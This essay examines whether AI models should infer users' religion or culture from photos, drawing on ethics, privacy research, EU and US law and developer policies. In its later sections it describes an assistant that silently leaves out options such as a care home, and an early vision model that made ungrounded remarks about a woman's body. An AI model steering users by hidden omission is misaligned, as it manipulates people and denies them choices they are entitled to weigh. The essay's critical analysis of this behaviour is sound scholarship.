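When an answer only uses an example that mentions a parish, G and L are both tiny, and asking the user even a short question could be more trouble than it is worth. When an answer might leave out the care home, L is large, and the question would have to be very burdensome to outweigh it. The argument that asking takes too much effort is therefore most convincing when adaptation matters least.

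Some people also avoid explaining themselves for reasons other than effort. *Culturally Adapted Mental Health Services*, a summary of a 2016 review by Smith and Trimble, describes clients who wonder whether a therapist will respect their beliefs but may not say so. An assistant that noticed this worry could spare the user an awkward conversation. But an assistant can respect someone's beliefs without knowing them in advance, and a user who would rather not discuss her faith may not want an assistant to infer it from objects on her wall.

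## Why a correct guess can still wrong the user

Many of the harms described so far depend on an error. If the assistant mistakes a nonbeliever for a Catholic, or exaggerates what Catholics think, its advice won't suit the user, and better recognition or better surveys would help. But suppose the assistant gets everything right in the living-room example. The user hung the crucifix, goes to Mass, and believes that children should take in their parents. The assistant infers all of this from the photo and tailors its reply accordingly. The user may still object to being judged as a Catholic, or to the assistant drawing conclusions about religion from a picture of a rug.

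### Respect for a person's choices

People who object to stereotypes often say they want to be treated as individuals. This demand must allow some generalizing, since a doctor has to consider a patient's age. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Benjamin Eidelson gives the demand a narrower meaning. His main subject is the US Supreme Court's treatment of race, but his account covers judgments about people in general.

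Eidelson argues that people are individuals because each has a will and partly shapes a life through choices. Physical separateness doesn't explain individuality, since rocks are separate too, and conjoined twins are two individuals although their bodies are joined. Respecting people as individuals therefore means respecting their autonomy, which has two requirements. Anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of that person's own choices. Anyone predicting what a person will do must also leave room for them to choose differently. A bar association that rejects an applicant because of an old conviction and ignores obvious signs of rehabilitation violates the first requirement, even if its statistics on reoffending are accurate.

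Neither condition rules out using statistics. Eidelson compares them to Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. A passenger uses a bus driver as a means of getting to work, but doesn't wrong the driver as long as the passenger also recognizes them as a person. Similarly, someone can consider a person's group without ignoring everything else about them. Eidelson had already argued in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that the duty doesn't require people to stop generalizing.

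The crucifix is a better basis for a judgment than skin color would be, because the user chose to hang it. But if the user has also mentioned working nights, or years of quarrels with the mother, and the assistant still reasons mainly from the crucifix, it fails the first condition. It arguably fails even if the user has mentioned nothing like this, since evidence it could get by asking one short question is reasonably available. And if it leaves the care home out of its advice because devout Catholics rarely want one, it fails the second condition by treating the decision as already made.

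A reply that begins "As a Catholic, you'll want to keep her close" could be disrespectful even if the assistant has no attitude toward the user. In Eidelson's basic sense, disrespect depends on the attitude of whoever acts. But he also describes a child who raises her middle finger at a stranger on the subway without knowing what it means. Her embarrassed parent can fairly call the gesture disrespectful because of how people will take it, and the same could be true of the assistant's reply. The assistant's developers do have attitudes, and they are at fault if they know how such replies come across and don't care.

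### Can a true belief wrong someone?

Rima Basu, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, thinks people can wrong others merely by what they believe. *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* points out that people care what others think of them as well as how others act. The main example in Basu's *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* is Spencer, a waiter who believes that a Black diner will tip less than white diners. Basu thinks Spencer wrongs the diner even though he cites a study that found such a difference on average and claims to feel no ill will.

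Basu argues against the view that Spencer does nothing wrong unless he gives worse service. She imagines a racist hermit who finds a newsletter with a photo of a man named Sanjeev and decides that Sanjeev smells of curry. Sanjeev happens to have just cooked curry, so the belief is true, and he will never learn of it. Basu thinks the hermit may still wrong him, much as an unfaithful partner wrongs someone who never finds out. She accepts that the biased habits of thought that produce such beliefs matter too, but considers them only part of the explanation for the wrong.

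Basu asks readers to assume from the start that Spencer commits a wrong, so her argument won't persuade someone who doubts this. In one of her own cases, two police officers believe, based on statistics, that a resident has an open arrest warrant. One stops the resident, while the other holds back because he knows that the system is corrupt. The second officer seems commendable although he holds the same belief, which shows the appeal of the view that beliefs alone don't wrong people. Basu says she aims only to show that some beliefs can wrong people, and she leaves open which ones do.

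"This user is Catholic and feels a duty to her mother" is probably not one of them, because it isn't demeaning. The objection has more force if the photo shows a prayer rug and the assistant infers that the user expects his wife to do all the caring. Many people would resent that assumption, including some for whom it is true.

It's also doubtful whether an assistant has beliefs. However, Ma and Valton, an ethicist of belief and a machine learning scientist, suggest that an algorithm can wrong people through its predictive beliefs. Their example is COMPAS, which US courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. If Ma and Valton are mistaken, Basu's objection applies only to people who come to believe the assistant's guess, for instance by reading a saved note about the user.

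In *Radical moral encroachment* (2019), Basu proposes that the amount of evidence a belief needs can rise with the moral stakes. The earlier comparison of gains and losses can express a rough version of this idea. Let p be the probability that a guess is right, G the gain if it is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and W the moral cost of guessing at all. The guess is worth making only if

pG − (1 − p)L − W > 0, or p > (L + W) / (G + L).

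If G and L are equal and W is zero, any probability above 50% is enough, so the 58% guess based on the crucifix qualifies. If W rises to half of G, the guess needs a probability above 75%. If W equals G, even certainty isn't enough. The formula captures Basu's view only loosely, because she is concerned with when beliefs are justified, not with payoffs. It does show that more accurate technology would make the loss L rarer but would not remove W.

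### One fault or several

In *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* (2025), Erin Beeghly, a philosopher at the University of Utah, doubts that a single fault explains every bad stereotype. According to Katherine Puddifoot's *Book Review* (2026), Beeghly defines stereotyping broadly, as judging people by their group membership, so some stereotyping is harmless. She then considers several possible faults, including failure to treat people as individuals, prejudice, harm, disrespect, and damage to equality or freedom. Each is present in some wrongful cases but not all.

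The living-room example supports her view, because different replies go wrong in different ways. Suggesting that someone from the parish could visit involves no prejudice and little harm, though the user may find it intrusive. Not mentioning a care home limits the user's freedom without showing contempt. And if an assistant steers thousands of Catholics toward home care and everyone else toward paid help, it widens a difference between groups even when every guess is right, and no single user would notice.

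Puddifoot mainly objects that such a list doesn't settle disagreements. Beeghly gives weight to the experience of people who have faced stereotypes, but under her broad definition everyone has faced them. One Catholic user may find the parish suggestion thoughtful and another presumptuous. Asking more people would show how common each reaction is, but a developer would still have to decide what the assistant should do for both users.

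### In defense of reliable statistics

Defenders of statistical judgments reply that ignoring relevant evidence makes judgments worse, and that bad judgments also hurt people. Hinsch (2022), in *Differences That Make a Difference*, defines statistical profiling as estimating what individuals will do based on the group they can be assigned to. By this definition, a doctor who orders a scan because of a patient's age is profiling, and few patients would object.

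Defenders can add that all evidence about a person is ultimately statistical. If the user writes, "I promised Mum I'd never put her in a home," the assistant has to predict what the user will do from how people who make such promises usually behave. Liu and Liang (2020), in *What It Means to Respect Individuality*, report a criticism of this kind, that "individualized" evidence is not fundamentally different from statistics, but they defend the distinction. The promise is at least something this user did and chose to mention, which on Eidelson's account gives it a weight that a survey of Catholics lacks.

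Using group information can also be considerate. Eidelson argues that respect sometimes requires attention to race. If racial bias has distorted an applicant's record, an admissions officer who ignores race will misjudge what the applicant has achieved. In a more everyday case, a hospice nurse sees a rosary by the bed and asks whether the patient would like to see a priest. The nurse is making an inference from an object, but most patients would probably welcome the question.

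Even some people who accept statistical discrimination want limits on it. *The Ethics and Etiquette of Statistical Discrimination*, a blog post, suggests a norm of giving people a chance when doing so takes little effort, like letting another driver merge in traffic. It also mentions promises as a limit. Professors could judge students more accurately by combining classroom performance with outside information, but they are supposed to grade on performance alone, partly because universities sell the service of judging people as individuals. Both limits apply to an assistant. It can mention the care home in one line, and a company that advertises a *personal* assistant has arguably promised to attend to the individual user.

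The defense is a good argument against banning all group-based inferences, but it doesn't justify every use of them. When the nurse asks her question, the patient hears the offer and can decline it, but a user can't decline an inference that leads the assistant to silently leave out the care home.

### Three questions for designers

Jin and colleagues suggest that designers ask three questions about any use of implicit personalization, each based on a school of moral philosophy:

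- Consequences: does the personalized answer do more good than the ordinary one, for whom, and over what period?
- Duties: does using the person's background break a law or regulation, such as a privacy or antidiscrimination rule?
- Agreement: would people accept the practice after wide discussion, and have users been told about it and asked for consent?

The second question is narrower than what most philosophers mean by duty. The assistant could fail both of Eidelson's conditions without breaking any law. Jin and colleagues add that if a system stores someone's background, designers should consider how it might be used later and who else might see it.

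The test cases have different moral implications. British and American users benefit from getting different answers about footballs. Writing worse essays for people who use African American English or make second-language mistakes would be wrong, though only one of seven models showed a clear difference. The third case is mixed, because wrong answers may please the users who get them but also spread misinformation. In this case, users stated a true or false belief and then asked about something else. GPT-4 answered about 89% of questions correctly for users with a true belief, and about 7 percentage points fewer for users with a false one.

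Jin and colleagues don't discuss photos. For the living room, still assuming that every guess is correct, the three questions might give these verdicts:

| What the assistant does | Consequences | Duties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a visitor from the parish | Slightly helpful | Depends on local rules about religious data | Likely, if users know about the guess |
| Leaves out the care home | Pleasant now, possibly harmful later | Depends on the same rules | Unlikely |
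| Saves "Catholic" for later answers | Convenient, but risky if others see it | More doubtful, because the data is stored | Depends on who can see it |

The questions conflict most clearly in the first row. The parish suggestion can do some good even if the user never learns about the guess, but it fails the third question until someone tells the user. The reverse can also happen. A user who wants to hear that her faith settles the matter might gladly consent to a slanted reply that leaves her exhausted a year later. Jin and colleagues offer no rule for such conflicts and recommend discussing each case separately.

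### What the photo was for

Requiring that users know about the guess raises the issue of privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) explains that these norms depend on the type of information, the social context, the recipient and the terms on which the information is passed on. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss test results with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

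The theory applies even to information that isn't secret. Nobody minds if a plumber who comes to fix a tap sees the crucifix. But if he kept a file on his customers' religions, he would violate the norms of the visit, even if every entry was true and he had looked only at what was in front of him. Similarly, a user who sends a photo for decorating advice is sharing information about furniture so that the assistant can help arrange it. Religion is a different type of information, and a request about a rug doesn't give the assistant permission to infer it.

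A defender of guessing could answer that the context changes once the user asks about the mother, because the user may then expect the assistant to draw on everything in the conversation. This is a fair objection, and the theory can't easily resolve it because norms for talking to AI assistants are still forming. Studies of what users find acceptable are therefore useful evidence.

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that shows people what a model could infer from their own ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users reviewed 215 such inferences. They were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some disliked inferences that misrepresented them, while others disliked correct ones that they wanted hidden or thought the system had no need to know. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the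 company that runs the assistant doing so.

The sample is small, and regular ChatGPT users probably trust it more than most people do. The distinction between assistant and advertiser is also becoming less clear. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on the content of conversations.

Companies also can't treat sending a message or a photo as consent to whatever a model infers from it. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 Americans judged what a model could infer from short texts and did only a little better than chance. In a 2025 version of the paper, nearly half were concerned once they saw the inference. Participants also tried to rewrite the texts to prevent it, with only partial success. The study used text, but a photo may be even harder to check, since people often overlook what is in the background.

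### What a phone gives away

The largest of these experiments is the phone-data study mentioned earlier, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. In it, 465 people in the United States let an app called Priva-See analyze their photos, calendars, contacts and locations. The app took only ten photos from each phone, favoring those likely to be sensitive, such as screenshots and pictures in folders labeled "private." Two open models then produced five inferences about each person, and participants rated the inferences about themselves.

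Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 30.9% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. About 4.5% of the inferences concerned religion, 2.4% politics, and 1.4% sexual orientation. In one case, the model concluded from organization names in the contacts that the user was probably Mormon. In another, it inferred from a neighborhood's reputation for diversity that the user might be involved in the LGBTQ+ community.

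The errors were often close to the truth. A third of them concerned income, as when a model assumed that someone in a wealthy area was wealthy. The timing was wrong in 18.7% of them, and in 11.9% the fact was true of someone else. For example, a model inferred that one user had a personal connection to a horse, but the person next to it in the photos was the user's daughter.

People were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones, which counts against the idea that accurate profiling is always creepy. When they disliked an accurate inference, they usually said that the subject was sensitive or private (65.3%). Whether a correct guess harms the user therefore seems to depend largely on the topic, since religion is more sensitive for many people than their taste in furniture.

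Participants also said how comfortable they would be sharing each type of data with a social media company, both before and after using the app. Comfort fell for all four types, and most for photos. About 52% said they would change the permissions they give to apps, while 28% said they would not. These are stated intentions, and the researchers acknowledge that some participants may have exaggerated their concern to please them.

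An earlier paper, *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024), tested how much seven models could infer from Reddit photos alone. Most of the photos showed no people. The best model inferred 77.6% of private attributes correctly. The eight main attributes included age, sex, income, location and marital status, but not religion. One example is a photo of a dormitory room, which someone might post to ask how to arrange the furniture. GPT-4V recognized a football team's logo on the wall and inferred that the occupant was probably from Wisconsin.

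Human annotators chose the correct answers by studying the same photos, so the score partly measures agreement with the annotators. The models tested are now very old. Tömekçe and colleagues found that more capable models were more accurate, so current ones probably do better.

The lasting result may be that a model was about 480 times faster and 117 times cheaper than a human annotator. People could always study a stranger's living room for signs of religion, but hardly anyone had a reason to spend the time. That protected users, but it no longer does when a model can study every photo at almost no cost.

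### People who never sent a photo

Inferences often concern someone other than the user. In the Priva-See study, 9.6% of inferences were about a relative or a relationship, and 23.9% were about "the user or someone close to them." One participant didn't want it to be obvious who in their life was recovering from addiction. Those people hadn't installed an app or given permission. The mother in the living-room example is in the same position. If the crucifix is hers, the assistant has inferred her religion from a photo she may not know exists.

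Smart glasses greatly increase the number of such bystanders. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 products released between September 2023 and June 2026, nearly all with a camera of at least 8 megapixels. The glasses show an AI model what the wearer sees, and some can recognize faces and create virtual contact cards. Because the processors in the frame are too weak to run the largest models, the glasses usually send demanding tasks to remote computers. Yuan and colleagues note that richer sensing raises privacy concerns for wearers and bystanders, and they list lifelong personalized memory among the field's research challenges.

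A person who takes a photo at least chooses what to point the camera at. Continuous capture involves no such choice, so small chances add up. Suppose each hour of recording has a 2% chance of showing something that reveals a particular neighbor's religion. Over 100 hours, the chance of capturing it at least once is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The 2% figure is invented, and today's glasses keep their main processor asleep much of the time to save power. But a care worker wearing such glasses would enter several homes a day. Jin and colleagues recommend telling users about the inferences and asking for their consent, which would not protect the people who live in those homes.

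### Where a correct guess is dangerous

An accurate guess can endanger some people. In parts of the world, leaving the majority religion, having a same-sex partner or supporting the opposition can lead to prison or violence. A wrong guess can also endanger people there, but a correct one is harder for them to deny.

A correct guess can harm the user even if the company means well. A reply that mentions "you and your boyfriend" may appear on a tablet the whole family uses. Police can obtain a saved note through a legal order, and criminals can steal it in a breach. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* describes a precedent involving location data. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Gravy Analytics, which had collected and sold data revealing visits to places of worship and other sensitive locations. In 2025, hackers stole terabytes of the company's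 location data, which came from thousands of apps, including Tinder.

This kind of harm may not show up in an average. If adapting answers to religion gives 9,999 users a slightly better reply and exposes one convert to arrest, the average effect may still be positive. The convert would hardly agree to that, so the question of informed agreement matters most in such cases.

An assistant could stop guessing only where guesses are dangerous, but it would then have to work out where the user lives and what is unsafe to reveal there. A small crucifix may be an ordinary decoration in Kraków but evidence of a secret conversion somewhere else. Researchers have learned little about how people in places where exposure is dangerous view these inferences. Priva-See's participants all lived in the United States, where most of them could discuss their religion with a stranger at little risk.

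## What the law and AI developers allow

In the European Union, a company may break the law by letting its assistant infer a user's religion from a photo, even if the guess is right and nobody else sees it. American law has no general rule of this kind. Developers' own rules for their models mostly concern what a model may state about a person in a picture.

### Religion as a special category of data

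The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including photos in a user's account. A company needs a legal basis to process this information, such as a contract with the user. Article 9 also prohibits processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These include data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and data that reveal someone's race or ethnicity, politics, religion, philosophical convictions or union membership.

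A crucifix on a wall is indirect evidence of someone's religion, so the rule on special-category data matters here only if it covers what people can deduce. The Court of Justice of the EU decided that it does in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually called case C-184/20 by lawyers. Lithuanian law required people who ran publicly funded organizations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online with the names of spouses and partners. Readers could deduce a man's sexual orientation from the name of a male partner, so the Court held that publishing such names counts as processing special-category data.

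The GDPR protects data "revealing" someone's origins, opinions or beliefs and data "concerning" their health or sex life. The Court accepted that "revealing" fits indirect evidence, while "concerning" suggests a more direct link. But it treated both the same way, partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses both words, and partly because the law is meant to provide a high level of protection.

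The formal ruling mentions only sexual orientation. According to *Special category data by inference*, an analysis on the legal blog Inside Privacy, it also covers religion, ethnicity and politics. That is probably right, because religion is among the traits that data can "reveal." This wording supports protection against indirect disclosure more clearly for a crucifix than it did for a partner's name.

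In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court went further and said that Article 9 can apply even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. If an assistant wrongly labels a Methodist tourist as Buddhist, the company can't use the error as a defense.

Taken literally, these rulings could make almost any photo of a home sensitive. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site, published a similar complaint that the provision is hard to apply because AI can make almost any data relevant to a sensitive trait. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, reads the provision more narrowly in its guidelines on video surveillance. Under these guidelines, footage of someone in a wheelchair isn't automatically special-category data, but it becomes so if a company processes it to deduce something about the person's health.

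By that standard, an assistant could describe the loose rug without triggering Article 9, but using the crucifix to infer the user's faith would trigger it. But the guidelines date from 2020, and the Court has since said that the company's aim doesn't matter. It is still unsettled how far the literal reading extends, but deliberately inferring a user's faith from a photo falls under Article 9 on either reading.

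A belief that children should take in their parents is harder to classify because it isn't obviously a religious or philosophical belief in the legal sense. But in the care-home example, the assistant infers that the user is Catholic before it infers this belief, so it has already used a special category of data.

### What counts as explicit consent

A summary of the Lithuanian case by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) names two of the exceptions to Article 9: explicit consent and substantial public interest. An assistant that gives family advice could hardly claim the second. For consent to be valid under the GDPR, the following must hold:

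- The user has a real choice, and refusing doesn't cost them a service that could work without the data.
- The request names the specific purpose, such as inferring religion from photos to adapt advice.
- The user knows who will process the data and what for.
- The user agrees in an express statement, for example by ticking an empty box beside a clear sentence. Silence or continued use isn't enough.
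- Withdrawing consent is as easy as giving it.
- The company can prove that the user consented.

Sending a photo of a rug meets none of these conditions. Turning on a switch labeled "personalization" probably isn't enough either, unless the text beside it mentions religion or another sensitive trait. If a crucifix in a photo belongs to the user's mother, the user can't consent on her behalf.

Article 9 also exempts data that a person has "manifestly made public." This might cover a politician's campaign photo in front of a party banner, but it doesn't cover a photo of a wall at home that someone sends in a private chat, even if every visitor to the house has seen that wall.

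A user who writes "We're Catholic, so what does the Church teach?" has not necessarily given explicit consent either. A company that uses the statement only to answer the question has a much better case than one that stores the user's religion for later use.

### The ban on biometric categorization

The EU's AI Act adds rules on AI systems to the GDPR's rules on data. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has banned certain AI practices. Violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that "categorise individually natural persons based on their biometric data" to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. It makes an exception for labeling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which developers may need to do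 to check whether a dataset represents every group.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list five conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. Someone must put the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must also be a biometric categorization system, categorize people individually, rely on their biometric data, and have the objective of inferring one of the listed traits. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

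The Act defines biometric data as data resulting from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require that the data could identify anyone. Software that estimates ethnicity from a face can therefore fall under the ban even if it doesn't identify the person.

"Behavioral" might seem to include a bookshelf, since people fill shelves by buying and reading books. But the Commission means behavior that shows in the body, such as a way of walking or typing. It also expressly excludes clothes and accessories, with scarves and crosses as its examples. Applied to the cues in a typical photo, the definition gives these results:

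| Visual cue | Biometric? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Yes | A physical characteristic, and the Act's own example |
| Skin color | Yes | Physical, though the Commission would allow sorting by color alone |
| Way of walking, in a video | Yes | Behavior measured from the body |
| Tattoo | Apparently | The Commission's examples of banned systems include one that infers religion from tattoos |
| Headscarf or cross on a necklace | No | Clothing or accessory |
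| Crucifix on the wall, bookshelf | No | Not a characteristic of anyone's body |

The distinction between a tattooed cross and one on a chain looks arbitrary, because the wearer chose both. The AI Act's ban also covers some of the least reliable evidence while leaving out some of the best. A company may not sell software that guesses people's politics from their faces, which Kosinski's experiments suggest works only modestly, but the ban wouldn't stop it from guessing their politics from a campaign poster on the wall. The GDPR still applies to both kinds of guess.

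The line may be hard to enforce in practice, because a vision-language model processes the face, the scarf and the room together. If it infers that a woman in a headscarf is Muslim, it may have relied on the scarf, on her features or on both. Researchers could test this by changing one and keeping the other, as Howard and colleagues did. In their American scenes, changing only the person's appearance changed the values Gemma 3 listed.

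It's also unclear whether a general assistant meets the condition about objectives. The Act defines a biometric categorization system as one whose purpose is to assign people to categories, and an assistant's purpose is to answer questions. One of the Commission's examples of a banned system analyzes faces in users' uploaded photos to guess their politics and send them targeted messages. An assistant that adjusts its political answers to the user's face would do something similar, though perhaps nobody designed it to.

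Under the guidelines, the bans still apply to general-purpose systems, and providers should build in feasible safeguards against prohibited behavior they can reasonably foresee. For bans tied to a specific purpose, like this one, a provider may have to rely mainly on its terms of use and instructions. A private person who asks an assistant to guess a stranger's religion from a selfie doesn't have the duties of a professional user, but the assistant's provider still has its own duties.

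### Changes to both laws

The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The AI Act part has become law, while the GDPR part is still a proposal.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The original proposal didn't change the list of banned practices (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*), but the final law added two bans, covering AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material. *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives December 2, 2026 as their start date. None of these summaries mentions a change to the ban on inferring religion or politics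 from biometric data.

The Act classifies biometric categorization by sensitive traits as high-risk where it doesn't ban it, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for many high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. The amendments also give companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could help a developer check whether its assistant gives Catholic and atheist users different advice, which is difficult without data on users' religion.

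According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025), a leaked draft of changes to the GDPR would have limited the enhanced protection to data that *directly* reveal a sensitive trait, excluding traits that a company infers. That would have undone much of the Lithuanian ruling. The enhanced protection would still have covered a user's statement "I'm Catholic", but not a guess based on the crucifix.

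The Commission dropped the idea before publishing the proposal (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The proposal still contains an exception for sensitive data in AI systems. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of presentation slides, describes it as allowing "incidental or residual" processing of this data when a company develops or operates an AI system. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked for clarity about the exception's scope. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the changes would weaken protection for both explicit and inferred sensitive data.

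How much the exception would matter for photos depends on the meaning of "incidental." If a user sends a picture of a rug with a crucifix in the background, processing the crucifix seems incidental. Once the assistant uses the crucifix to decide what to say about a care home, the processing is no longer incidental in any ordinary sense. But a company might not know that its model was doing this, and might claim the exception in good faith.

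The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data and let companies use sensitive data for AI training under added safeguards, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that they would also let companies cite a "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data, while giving people a right to object. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states. Until they finish, Article 9 applies as the Court has interpreted it.

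### American rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules depend largely on the state. Illinois has the strictest law on faces, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company must give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is intentional or reckless.

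The Illinois law excludes photographs, but courts have applied it to face measurements that software extracts from them. It doesn't cover information about a person's living room. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law also doesn't cover numerical "face signatures" that can't identify anyone. An assistant that guesses ethnicity from a face without being able to recognize the person might therefore fall outside the Illinois law but still breach European rules.

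Colorado comes closest to regulating the inference itself. Its privacy rules define "sensitive data inferences" as those a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate traits such as ethnic origin, religious beliefs or sexual orientation. The listed traits don't include political opinions. Companies generally need consent for sensitive data inferences, with a narrow exception that requires, among other things, that the purpose be obvious to a reasonable consumer and that the company delete the inference within 24 hours. An assistant that saves "Catholic" after seeing a user's living room would not qualify for the exception.

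California counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers who ask for their data are generally entitled to see these inferences. That right would help a user find a note an assistant had saved about their religion, but not a guess that affected a single answer and left no record.

Under discrimination law, what a company did matters more than how it learned about someone. Federal law prohibits discrimination by race, religion and national origin in housing, credit and employment. A real estate agent who shows Black buyers only Black neighborhoods commits illegal "steering," and the neighborhood recommendations that Kantharuban and colleagues collected look similar. It is unsettled whether the same rule applies to a general assistant that only answers a question. The legal risk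 is clearer if a landlord, bank or employer uses the assistant to deal with applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a supplier of hiring software could face discrimination claims as an agent of the employers who used it.

The federal Fair Housing Act could even apply to the care-home question, because courts have treated some care facilities as housing under the Act. A chain of care homes might be liable if the assistant on its website steered people away because their photos suggested they were Catholic. If the user's own phone assistant did the same, the law would probably offer no remedy.

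### What developers tell their models

In 2023, OpenAI first let ChatGPT accept images, using a version of GPT-4 called GPT-4V. The model's system card, a report on its risks and test results, defined "ungrounded inferences" as conclusions that the image and the user's text don't justify. When testers showed an early version a picture of a woman and asked what advice it would give her, the model focused on body weight and body positivity, although the testers had not mentioned her weight or asked for a description of her.

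To fix this, OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences, such as the personality type of someone in a photo. In OpenAI's internal test, the finished model refused 100% of these requests. But the test only covered requests to name a trait, so it doesn't show whether a person's appearance would still influence the model's advice, as it had in the example.

The 2024 system card for GPT-4o refined the rule for voice recordings. The model had to refuse to infer traits such as race, religion or politics, but could give a cautious answer about an accent. Training raised the share of correct responses from 60% to 84%. The 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini again reported tests with photos, using questions such as which of two people is smarter. All these tests measured replies to explicit questions about a person.

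OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, contains broader rules that bear on silent adaptation. Under the December 2025 version, models must not steer users by concealing relevant facts or by emphasizing some viewpoints and omitting others. They also shouldn't change their stance just to agree with the user. But the rule on steering concerns an assistant that pursues its own agenda. A model that leaves out the care home because it predicts the user would dislike it has no such agenda, so it is debatable whether it breaks the rule.

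Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude has more general principles that fit the case better. Under them, Claude should not create false impressions through selective emphasis or assume too much about what a user "really" wants. Anthropic tells Claude that if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. An assistant that shortens a list of options because of a crucifix in a user's photo would seem to fail that test. Anthropic also cautions Claude against making assumptions about a user's age from inconclusive evidence, but the constitution has no comparable instruction about inferring religion or culture from photos.

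Another of its principles is to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. A developer might cite this in favor of adaptation, to avoid giving a Jordanian user the same advice as a Finn, or against it, to avoid treating every Jordanian alike.

Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from collecting or misusing private information, including biometric data, without permission. In 2024, Anthropic also published standing instructions for Claude to act as if it were "completely face blind." That rule prevented Claude from naming people it recognized, but it would not have stopped Claude from drawing conclusions about an unnamed person's beliefs.

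Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI similarly forbids using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent. It also restricts automated decisions made without human supervision that could harm people's rights in areas such as housing and employment. For Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature, Google aims to have Gemini avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, though Gemini may discuss these data if the user asks. Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to covering unrequested guesses, but Google's example is health, not religion or culture.

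### Tests of silent adaptation

A model can follow a rule against naming a trait by refusing to answer, as Gemma 4 mostly did when researchers asked it for a stranger's values. To check whether a model silently adapts its answers to visual cues, a developer has to compare its complete answers to the same question with different cues.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an OpenAI study, tested whether ChatGPT responds differently to users based on their names. The researchers gave it identical requests from users whose names suggested different genders or ethnicities, and used another model to look for patterns in the differences. In one example, when asked for simple "ECE" projects, an older model suggested early childhood education projects to Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to William. Neither reply mentioned gender, and neither user would have known that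 the other got a different one. OpenAI reported that less than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype.

In a related test of political even-handedness, Anthropic gives Claude matched requests from opposing political positions, and a grader compares the quality of the replies. Because the requests state or imply the political view, the test shows whether Claude treats opposing sides alike but doesn't show whether it guesses a user's side from other evidence.

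Neither test uses photos, and no developer appears to have published a version that does. OpenAI's method would need only modest changes to vary the wall in the picture instead of the name. The grader would need different instructions, though. A reply that recommends having the mother move in but omits the care home contains no offensive stereotype, so a grader that checks only for stereotypes could pass it.

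## Asking, offering several views and other ways to adapt

An assistant that has seen the crucifix can respond to the care-home question in at least five ways. These invented replies show how each might begin:

| Policy | Opening of the reply |
|---|---|
| Silent inference | "It will mean a lot to have her close. Start with the spare room, where she'll need a bed she can get out of safely." |
| Stated inference | "I saw a crucifix in your photo and assumed your faith might matter here, so I've started with care at home. Tell me if that's wrong." |
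| Short question | "What does your mother want, and how much care could you give without wearing yourself out?" |
| Several views | "Some families feel a parent belongs at home. Others think a good care home is kinder to everyone, or that the choice is hers alone. Here is what each would involve." |
| Saved preferences | "You asked me to remember that your mother's independence matters most to you, so I've started with help in her own home. Is that still right?" |

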